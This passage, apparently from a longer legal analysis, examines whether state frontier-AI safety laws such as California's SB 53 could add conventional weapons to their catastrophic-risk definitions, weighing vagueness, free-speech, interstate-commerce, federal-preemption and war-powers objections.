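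A law with an open list of harms can be hard to follow even if it survives a vagueness challenge, because the developer doesn't know before an attack what the weapon will be. With a closed list, the developer can test its model against each entry and stop. An open list also requires it to decide which unlisted attacks are foreseeable enough to investigate, and no amount of testing will prove that it has thought of everything.

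How much the clause's vagueness matters depends on the penalties for a developer that misjudges what it covers. Under SB 1047, such a developer could have broken the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the violation led to death, injury or property damage, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For the cheapest new model the bill covered, which would have cost $100 million to train, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have allowed damages, including punitive damages, and court orders.

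SB 53 is much milder. It makes a developer publish what it does about catastrophic risks, but doesn't make it pay for any resulting harm. MultiState reported that Wiener ended one message announcing the July 2025 amendments with the words "No liability". A developer that isn't sure whether microwave weapons count can discuss them in its framework and keep selling its model.

Extra disclosure has a drawback, because a company that must keep the promises in its framework may hesitate to make any about dangers it hasn't studied. This suggests that the clause might be a nuisance, but it falls well short of showing that the clause would be unfair in the way a vague criminal law is.

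SB 53's milder duties also come with some protection for honest mistakes. Under the law's good-faith exemption for misleading statements, a developer that reasonably concluded that its model added little to a drone attack should not be liable for saying so, even if a court later disagreed. The exemption does not cover failure to report an incident. A legislature that adopted the anchored clause could add a similar defence for developers that reasonably believed an attack fell outside the clause.

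### What severability would save

A severability clause tells courts to leave the rest of a law in force if they strike down part of it. SB 1047 had one, and a bill that restored an open-ended category should have one too. California courts can separate an invalid provision if the rest of the law makes grammatical sense, works on its own, and is something the legislature would have passed anyway.

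An open-ended category in its own paragraph should meet these conditions easily. The legislature has already passed SB 53 without one, which is good evidence that it was willing to pass the rest. *Johnson* is also reassuring, because the Supreme Court removed only the catch-all words and left the four named crimes and the rest of the definition in force.

The result would be less predictable if the drafter worked the same idea into the main sentence, for example by changing "any of the following" to "conduct including, but not limited to, the following". A court could probably still strike the added words. But a challenger would have a better argument that the whole definition was uncertain, and every important duty of large developers depends on that definition.

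Severability would not preserve coverage of conventional weapons, however, if the anchored clause were the only provision that reached them. If a court struck it down, the piloted drones, the substations and the new weapon would all fall outside the law again. A legislature could reduce this risk by putting named weapons in one paragraph and the anchored clause in another. If a court then struck down the anchored clause, developers would still have to assess explosives and autonomous weapons, and only unnamed weapons would fall outside the law.

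## Free-speech and interstate-commerce challenges to a wider duty

A developer could challenge a wider definition on two constitutional grounds besides vagueness. It could argue that the state is compelling it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, or burdening interstate commerce. It could already bring both claims against SB 53, so a drafter needs to know whether an amendment would strengthen either one. Naming a few weapons probably wouldn't strengthen them much. An open-ended clause would strengthen the free-speech claim, because developers would have to publish more of their own opinions about which dangers are serious.

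### How closely courts examine a duty to disclose

The First Amendment limits what a state can make a company say, and courts apply one of three tests depending on the statement required.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose those potential costs. Under this test, a state may require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

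*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of that test. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and abortion is a controversial topic. It also struck down a separate notice for unlicensed clinics, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it. A legislature that adds conventional weapons to its AI law should therefore put its evidence on the record, and GAO's attack plans would help show that the danger is more than hypothetical.

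When the lenient test doesn't apply, the result depends on whether the speech is commercial. Commercial speech is mainly advertising and offers to sell, but courts have extended the category to other information about a transaction, such as product warnings. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which means the state must show that the duty directly advances a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. Other compelled speech normally gets strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

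### Facts about a company and opinions about the world

California has recently lost two important cases over compelled reports, both in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to report twice a year on how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were non-commercial speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny, according to the court staff's summary. The court wrote that a company's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those terms and its reasons for them "are different in character and kind", as quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate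 Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024). Because the court classed the reports as non-commercial at the outset, it did not have to apply *Zauderer*. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* (2024) contrasts this approach with recent signals from the Supreme Court.

The closer precedent for frontier AI laws is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

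The court distinguished between the laws by what they required companies to report. It let California keep requiring companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy (Scopes 1 and 2). These were facts about a company's operations, and the court compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court also credited studies showing that such reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

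The Ninth Circuit held that the rest was probably unconstitutional. Scope 3 of SB 253 covers the emissions of suppliers, customers and others whom the company doesn't control. SB 261 failed for a different reason, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The law required companies to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and to judge how climate change should influence their business. The court treated these as value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject.

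| California law | What companies must report | Test applied | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 587 | How they define and treat contested kinds of content | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from their own operations and purchased energy | Intermediate scrutiny | In force |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions of suppliers, customers and others | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
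| SB 261 | Climate-related financial risks and responses to them | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
| AB 2013 | Summary of the data used to train an AI system | Intermediate scrutiny, in the trial court | In force during an appeal |

These were rulings on preliminary injunctions, so the courts decided only which side was likely to win. The *Sanchez* panel was also divided. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253, reasoning that emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. Further review is possible, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

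SB 53 already has features from both sides of the line in *Sanchez*. The results of a test that a developer has run on its own model are facts about its product, much like Scope 1 emissions. So is an account of an incident that has already happened. But a catastrophic risk assessment also involves predicting what strangers will do with the model, and a frontier AI framework explains the company's policies and how it sets its thresholds. A challenger would compare the assessment to SB 261 and the framework to the reports in *X Corp.*

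California could reply that manufacturers routinely warn about what customers might do with a product, and that nobody seriously disputes that a nerve agent attack is bad. I think this is a good reply, but it isn't certain to win, because the court in *Sanchez* objected to prediction as well as to politics.

### Suits against state AI laws

The most important pending case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025.

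In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose between models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He also found nothing in the law's text to support xAI's claim that California was trying to influence what its models say. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

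The legal test the courts choose may matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters argue for a more lenient test than the intermediate scrutiny that Bernal applied. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, regardless of which weapons those laws list. A lawyer supporting California told Transformer that he expected the courts to tend to favor the state.

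xAI also argues that AB 2013 is vague and that publishing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account of its own too general, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026). The property claim would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The same provision allows redactions for public safety, so a company wouldn't have to publish the details of a bomb design that its model had improved.

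In April 2026, xAI also sued Colorado over its law on discrimination by AI systems. The complaint combines free-speech, vagueness and equal-protection claims with an interstate-commerce claim, according to *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026).

No private suit against SB 53 itself was known by December 2026. It is less certain that no one has sued over the New York and Illinois acts. Transformer discusses how the AB 2013 case could endanger all three laws and mentions no direct challenge to any of them.

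### What each amendment would make a developer say

If a legislature added destructive devices to the weapon-assistance route, a large developer's disclosures would have to cover help with bombs. Whether a model can correct a faulty detonator circuit is a technical question about the developer's own product, and experts can check the answer. The developer would still have to predict misuse, as it already does for chemical weapons. Because the amendment would only require more of the same kind of speech, it would do little to strengthen a free-speech challenge.

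One objection is that experts disagree about how much models help with conventional attacks. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected a California requirement for cancer warnings on the weedkiller Roundup because the science was in dispute, as Legal Newsline's *California's 'ventriloquist' act has business world on its knee* recounts. But those warnings had to convey the state's message, whereas SB 53 doesn't prescribe a conclusion, and a developer that finds that its model doesn't help with such attacks can say so.

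The choice of weapons could matter more. The danger of truck bombs is hardly controversial, but gun policy divides Americans about as sharply as abortion does. If the clause covered ordinary rifles, a developer might argue that the state was forcing it to take a position on firearms. The argument isn't especially strong, because a developer can report whether its model helps a gunman choose a target without saying anything about gun control. Still, it gives a legislature another reason to leave rifles out, besides the weak evidence that models add much to mass shootings.

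The words "if the resulting attack is unlawful" in the illustrative clause create a similar problem. A developer that supplies an allied army might have to say whether it expects that army to break the laws of war. That is the sort of political judgement that troubled the court in both *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*. Limiting the clause to attacks inside the United States would remove most of the difficulty, but the clause would no longer cover attacks abroad.

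An open-ended clause copied from SB 1047 would be much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. A developer would have to decide which unlisted harms were "grave" and of "comparable severity" and therefore belonged in its framework. One company might include election interference or mass surveillance while another left both out, and either published framework would convey an opinion about what society should fear. Keeping SB 53's numerical threshold for the new category would narrow the range of possible answers.

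The anchored version requires much less of this. Experts may disagree about whether an attack takes specialist training, or whether it would be significantly harder without a model, but they don't have to rank social evils to decide. The developer would still have to choose which unlisted attacks to consider, and that choice involves more prediction than testing against a named weapon.

Supporters of an open clause can fairly reply that *X Corp.* concerned lawful speech that people disagree about politically, whereas every attack above the threshold involves mass casualties or enormous damage. A court that accepted this argument might treat even the open-ended assessment as a kind of product warning. But a legislature that relied on this argument after *Sanchez* would take a considerable risk, because the court listed prediction among SB 261's defects.

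A more cautious law would require developers to investigate a danger without making them publish an opinion on it. National Law Review's *Not Being an Ostrich Does Not Mean You Have to Crow* observes that the law may require a company's directors to know things that the state can't make the company say. A legislature could require developers to test whether their models help with bombs and to keep the results, while limiting the public report to which tests they ran and what happened. This testing duty would be heavier than anything in SB 53, but it would regulate conduct, and in *Sanchez* the availability of direct regulation counted against SB 261. A demanding safety rule can therefore be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a mild disclosure rule.

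### Burdens on commerce between states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer that this also limits state laws, even where Congress has not acted. This doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, applies mainly to protectionist laws. None of the three frontier AI laws favours local companies, and several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California.

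The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Since California imports almost all its pork, farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost of changing the pens. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule.

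The producers also relied on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" compared with a law's local benefits. They lost on this point by five votes to four, but the majority didn't agree on why. Some justices thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Others thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial enough burden. Six justices still accepted that courts could apply the test to laws that don't discriminate, so a developer could still bring a challenge under it.

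A narrow weapons clause would change that balance only slightly. Large developers would have to pay for some specialists and extra tests, which would produce better information about attacks that could kill residents. The evidence for that benefit is incomplete, but a challenger would have to show that the costs clearly outweighed the benefit. Covering every firearm would raise the costs and probably bring less benefit per test. An open-ended clause would make the costs hard to estimate.

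Definitions that vary by state would also add to the burden. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on lorries, partly because Arkansas required straight ones, so a lorry crossing both states would have had to change its mudguards on the way. Frontier AI laws don't conflict in this way. If Illinois's law covered explosives and California's didn't, a developer could assess explosives once and use the same framework in both states.

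The remaining question is how far a state's law reaches beyond its borders. New York's amended act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. California's SB 53 has no such express limit. Read literally, it would cover a company that trained a model in Texas and let only its own Texas staff use it. xAI similarly complains that Colorado's law regulates development and deployment entirely outside Colorado. Even after *Ross*, a state's legal position is weak if it directly regulates business with no connection to the state.

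California's courts would probably read a territorial limit into SB 53, because they presume that state laws don't apply outside California unless the legislature makes that clear. The large commercial models are used in California anyway. Business groups also brought an interstate-commerce claim against the state's climate laws, but the trial court narrowed the case to free speech before the appeal, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025).

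Widening the list of weapons wouldn't bring any new company or model under SB 53, so it wouldn't make the territorial problem worse. But a California legislator amending the act anyway could copy New York's limit into it. That would remove a challenger's easiest example and exempt hardly any model that Californians can reach.

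## Federal preemption of a wider state definition

Even if a wider definition survives every constitutional challenge, federal law could displace it. No federal statute does so as of December 2026. The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws by other means. The leading House bill would have barred states from adding to its rules on frontier AI, but its Democratic author now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

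Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. It is *express* when a federal statute bars states from regulating something. Even without such a ban, *conflict* preemption displaces a state law if nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. *Field* preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room, as with the radiation safety of nuclear power plants. All three depend on a law Congress has enacted, but weapons raise a separate question about federal powers over foreign affairs and defence.

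### Executive action without a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to contest state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of a federal broadband programme's funding.

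On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* notes that the framework called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". This request does not itself preempt any state law, and it suggests that the White House knew it needed a statute to do so.

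The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, went further on 1 July. It voted 2–0 to invite public comment on a draft policy statement that treats a state law such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

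EPIC's reply is a little too broad, because a federal agency can preempt state law through a binding regulation if Congress has authorized it to make one. A policy statement isn't a binding regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug-labelling case, the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of a label preempted state lawsuits. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court held that federal officials' enforcement priorities don't preempt state law.

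The administration's better argument is that these documents only point to conflicts with existing statutes. A court would then have to find a conflict for itself. The Colorado law in the FTC's example concerned discrimination by AI systems, and it is hard to see how a duty to disclose whether a model helps people build bombs would conflict with a federal ban on deceiving consumers. The task force can also bring constitutional claims that don't depend on preemption, such as the interstate-commerce claim.

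xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, and the state rewrote it before a court decided either suit. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Utah's frontier AI bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate without facing a lawsuit.

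A legislature that widened its definition now would therefore face political pressure, possible litigation and perhaps the loss of some broadband funding. Illinois passed its act despite similar opposition, so such pressure doesn't necessarily stop a bill, but a state would have to decide whether covering explosives justifies facing that opposition again.

### The federal definition of catastrophic risk

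Congress has had more trouble than the executive branch agreeing on preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then negotiated a narrower compromise under which federal safety duties would replace some state laws. They released it as a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. On 23 July they introduced its frontier safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

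The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same harm threshold, three routes and three exclusions. The main differences are in the weapon-assistance route, which covers help with the "development or release" of a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon".

The federal list is wider than the state lists because it adds cyber weapons. Suppose the group attacking substations used a model to write code that destroyed the grid's control systems. The state definitions exclude that attack because people directed it. It could qualify under the federal bill if the code is a "cyber weapon", a term the bill doesn't define. The federal bill thus partly restores coverage of human-directed cyberattacks, which California's legislature had dropped.

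The federal bill also omits the requirement that assistance be "expert-level" and requires only that it be "not publicly available". The omission makes little difference for nerve agents, because help that isn't publicly available is usually expert anyway. It would matter much more if Congress added conventional weapons, because a model's advice on how a particular person should carry out a shooting might be unavailable elsewhere without being expert.

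None of these changes extends the federal definition to guns, bombs or drones that a person controls. The piloted drones, the substation attack with guns and explosives, and the new weapon all remain outside it.

### Whether "weapon of mass destruction" would include a bomb

The June draft might have been different. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the draft's definition as covering a model that helps to develop "a weapon of mass destruction". That phrase usually suggests nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but a federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2332a, also applies it to any "destructive device" as defined in federal gun law, which includes a home-made bomb. Federal prosecutors used this statute against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, who used pressure-cooker bombs.

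If the draft had adopted that definition, it would have covered most of the explosive attacks that the state laws omit, but the reporter's phrase was probably shorthand. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, "CBRN uplift" and loss of control as the risks that auditors would assess under the same draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the draft's definitions largely aligned with those in the state laws, except that the draft didn't require the harm to arise from a "single incident". None of these accounts mentions section 2332a.

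The July bill removes the doubt because its definition lists the classes of weapon and neither uses the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" nor cites section 2332a. It also restores the words "single incident", so an attacker's campaign of smaller bombings could again fall below the threshold.

Congress could still close the gap with a short edit based on the criminal statute, replacing the four CBRN classes with "a weapon of mass destruction, as defined in 18 U.S.C. 2332a". The cross-reference would be essential because another federal definition, in 50 U.S.C. 2302, covers only chemical, biological and radiation weapons. With the cross-reference, the federal definition would cover the same explosives as part (i) of the illustrative named-weapons clause, but not drones that choose their own targets and carry small-calibre guns.

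Widening the definition to cover conventional weapons would have larger consequences in the federal bill than in a state law. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The largest developers would also have to retain licensed outside assessors to judge whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The public evidence on conventional weapons is a weak basis for taking a model off the market, so Congress could add explosives to the disclosure duties but not to the Secretary's emergency power.

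### Would an amended state definition survive?

If California added explosives and autonomous weapons to SB 53, whether federal law preempted the change would depend on which version of the federal bill Congress passed.

The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development to include deciding, before release, whether a model meets safety thresholds. An amended state duty to assess whether a model can help with bombs would almost certainly have fallen within that definition.

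A state couldn't easily have avoided the draft's clause by rewording its law. Bullock, a legal researcher who supports much of the draft but opposed its preemption clause, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that courts would probably have judged a state law by its effect rather than its label. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses, but California had banned the sale of meat from certain mistreated pigs. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses and was therefore preempted. By the same reasoning, a state that banned the sale of models whose developers hadn't tested whether they could help someone make a bomb would be regulating development.

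**The July bill** is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about frontier AI risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

The word "new" could refer to obligations that a state creates after the federal act, in which case an amendment that California passed beforehand would survive and states would have a reason to hurry. It could also refer to any obligations beyond the federal ones, whatever their date. The bill's sponsors seem to have meant the second reading, or something close to it. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which existed when Obernolte introduced the bill.

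California would have a stronger argument from the bill's own definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out conventional weapons. Most of the transparency and auditing provisions in section 9 concern "catastrophic risks", so a state duty to publish how a developer handles bomb-making would concern a different risk and arguably fall outside the preempted area. A narrower federal definition would therefore leave states more room to regulate other harms.

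Developers would answer that Congress chose its list deliberately and that state additions would frustrate that choice. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) described the bill as creating a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary also uses the language of field preemption when it refers to the governance functions the act "occupies". But a federal decision not to regulate something doesn't always stop a state from regulating it. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats didn't preempt a state lawsuit over a missing guard.

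The argument from the definition is much weaker for incident reports. Section 9's third area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and also mentions "catastrophic harm", which the bill doesn't define. A model-assisted bombing that killed 60 people would fit either phrase. California might therefore be able to require a developer to explain its policy on explosives but not to report an attack that used them.

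When the bill appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that drafting problems could extend its preemption clause on catastrophic risk to state laws on other dangers, such as AI that harms patients or consumers. ARI also objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the federal market for outside assessors would take years to establish. For conventional weapons, the wait would be indefinite because the bill contains no federal duty to replace the state one.

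Two other state measures could survive the July bill more easily. Section 9 doesn't mention whistleblower protection, so California could probably still amend the separate definition in its Labor Code to protect an employee who warned that a model could help someone build a bomb. A requirement that developers test their own models and keep the results might also survive, since it involves neither disclosure nor an outside auditor. A developer challenging that requirement would cite another part of the section, which preserves state laws on the *use* of AI only if they impose no model evaluation obligations on developers. That proviso limits a saving clause and doesn't itself prohibit anything, but a court might read it together with the section's prohibitions.

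The November rewrite would reverse the result. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline on 19 November 2026 that turns section 9(b) into floor preemption. The federal act would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. A state definition amended to cover explosives would probably count as more protective. The full text had not appeared by the end of November, so the exact test is unknown.

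| State measure on explosives | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework must cover explosives | Preempted for three years | Arguable, because the federal definition omits them | Survives if "more protective" |
| Report an attack above the threshold | Uncertain, because the attack follows deployment | Probably preempted | Survives if "more protective" |
| Protect employees who warn of the risk | Uncertain | Probably survives | Probably survives |
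| Developer must run its own tests | Preempted for three years | Arguable | Survives if "more protective" |

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would cause fewer difficulties. It would preempt state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. A developer can assess more weapons than federal law requires without breaking federal law, so a wider state definition should survive unless the final act treats extra duties as a conflict.

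### Who decides what is "more protective"

Unless the final text provides otherwise, courts would decide, probably after a developer sued to stop a state from enforcing its law. Congress has used other arrangements for privacy. Federal medical privacy rules preserve "more stringent" state laws and set out criteria for comparing state and federal requirements. Under the main federal financial privacy law, a federal agency determines whether a state's protection is greater.

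Who reviews state laws matters a great deal for a controversial amendment. The FRONTIER Act would give most rulemaking to an Under Secretary of Commerce appointed by the Secretary. If that official also ruled on state laws, an administration that disliked them could find that a longer list of weapons adds paperwork but no protection. Written criteria would limit the discretion to do this.

Congress would also have to decide whether courts should compare the laws as wholes or provision by provision. An amended SB 53 would be wider than the July bill on explosives but narrower in other ways. It requires expert-level assistance, doesn't cover human-directed attacks with cyber weapons, and doesn't require an independent audit. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the federal bill allows that much for each day. If a court compared the laws as wholes, it might find California's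 less protective and displace all of it, including the clause on explosives. If it compared them provision by provision, the federal rules would govern cyber weapons and audits, and California's explosives clause would survive.

Even under a provision-by-provision test, a developer could argue that a longer list of covered risks makes the public less safe by drawing its safety staff away from pathogens. A federal act could avoid this dispute by stating that a state law is more protective if it covers an additional risk and does not reduce any federal duty.

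A California drafter can't control the federal test, but can make the comparison easier. A separate paragraph for the new weapons would help here too. The legislature could also adopt the federal wording on cyber weapons and drop "expert-level" for the CBRN classes, keeping it only for explosives and autonomous weapons. The state's law would then be at least as wide as the federal definition on every listed weapon.

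### The complaint of a patchwork

The practical case for preemption is that national companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Obernolte and Trahan made a version of this argument when they released the June draft, writing that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough" in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an expected increase in AI adoption, a figure based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it provides almost no information about the cost of a longer weapons list.

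Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do so. Schruers also said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Neither problem would arise if a state added explosives to SB 53, because one framework could satisfy every state and the detailed duties apply only to large frontier developers.

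Schruers's warning about differing definitions is more accurate. If California listed destructive devices, New York listed every firearm and Illinois adopted an open-ended clause, developers would have to work out what each law covered before deciding what to assess. Reports to the three states would differ, and officials couldn't easily compare them. The extra cost would be modest for a very large company, but the differences would give supporters of preemption an example they don't have now, because the three definitions are nearly identical.

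The state laws' near-identical wording has already influenced Congress. As Bullock observes, some of the June draft's transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk still follows the state text closely. When state laws match, congressional drafters can adopt wording that companies already follow. If one state alone amended its law, the wording would be less settled, and drafters might keep the narrower version that the other two states share.

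Divergence between state laws could help Congress set a national standard. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, told the December panel that Congress should identify the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally. Under that approach, one state with a workable clause on explosives might be enough to raise the federal floor, especially if a year of disclosures showed that the duty was useful and cheap to comply with. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored Utah's failed bill, called the states "laboratories of democracy" for the same reason.

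Fiefia's position gives only limited support to a wider state definition. He wants states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Those risks plausibly include mass-casualty attacks planned with a model. A state legislature that added such attacks to its list would have to explain why it should act before Congress does, and the best explanation is that the leading federal bill omits them.

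Industry might also bargain harder for a federal ceiling if states added requirements above a federal floor. A floor sets a minimum but lets stricter state laws differ, so CCIA's members could face new federal duties while still having to comply with many different state laws. As states add requirements, a ceiling becomes more valuable to the companies, and they may offer Congress more to get one.

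The new Congress makes a federal ceiling less likely in the near term, but doesn't guarantee a federal floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. That is short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster, and of the two-thirds in both houses needed to override a presidential veto. The roundup also cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might proceed without him. Any bill the present Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

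A legislature that decides to act would do best to agree on a single clause with the other two states. Three matching amendments would avoid most of the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, and would give Trahan's office tested language to copy. But getting three legislatures and three governors to agree takes time, and the federal drafters could finalize their text first. A state could reduce that risk by publishing its proposed wording and sending it to them before its own bill passes, because adding a class of weapon to an unfinished bill is much easier than persuading Congress to amend an enacted one.

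## Whether states may legislate on weapons that touch national defence

Even if Congress never preempts the state laws, a developer could argue that weapons of war are a federal matter. The Constitution gives the federal government power over war and diplomacy, and a state clause on armed drones seems closer to those powers than states' usual software rules do. The argument is weak for attacks inside the United States, which states have always punished. It is stronger when a foreign army uses the model or a company supplies the US military.

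### The war powers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy, and it makes the President commander in chief. Without Congress's consent, a state may not keep troops or warships in peacetime, and it may not go to war unless an enemy has invaded or is about to.

In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), the Supreme Court read these provisions broadly. Le Roy Torres, an army reservist, came home from Iraq with damaged lungs and could no longer work as a state trooper. He sued Texas under a federal law that protects the jobs of returning service members, and Texas claimed a state's usual immunity from suit. The Court ruled 5–4 for Torres, reasoning that when the states joined the Union, they agreed that their sovereignty would yield to the federal power to build and maintain armed forces.

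*Torres* was about whether Congress could expose a state to lawsuits, which Congress had done by statute. Opponents of a weapons clause could cite the case for the broader idea that states have no role in military matters, but a state doesn't raise an army or obstruct one by asking a company whether its model helps people build bombs.

The present definitions also count against this objection because they already list nuclear weapons, which are far more closely tied to national defence than a pipe bomb is. If a state couldn't name a weapon of war in a disclosure law, the existing list would be invalid too.

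### State laws that affect foreign relations

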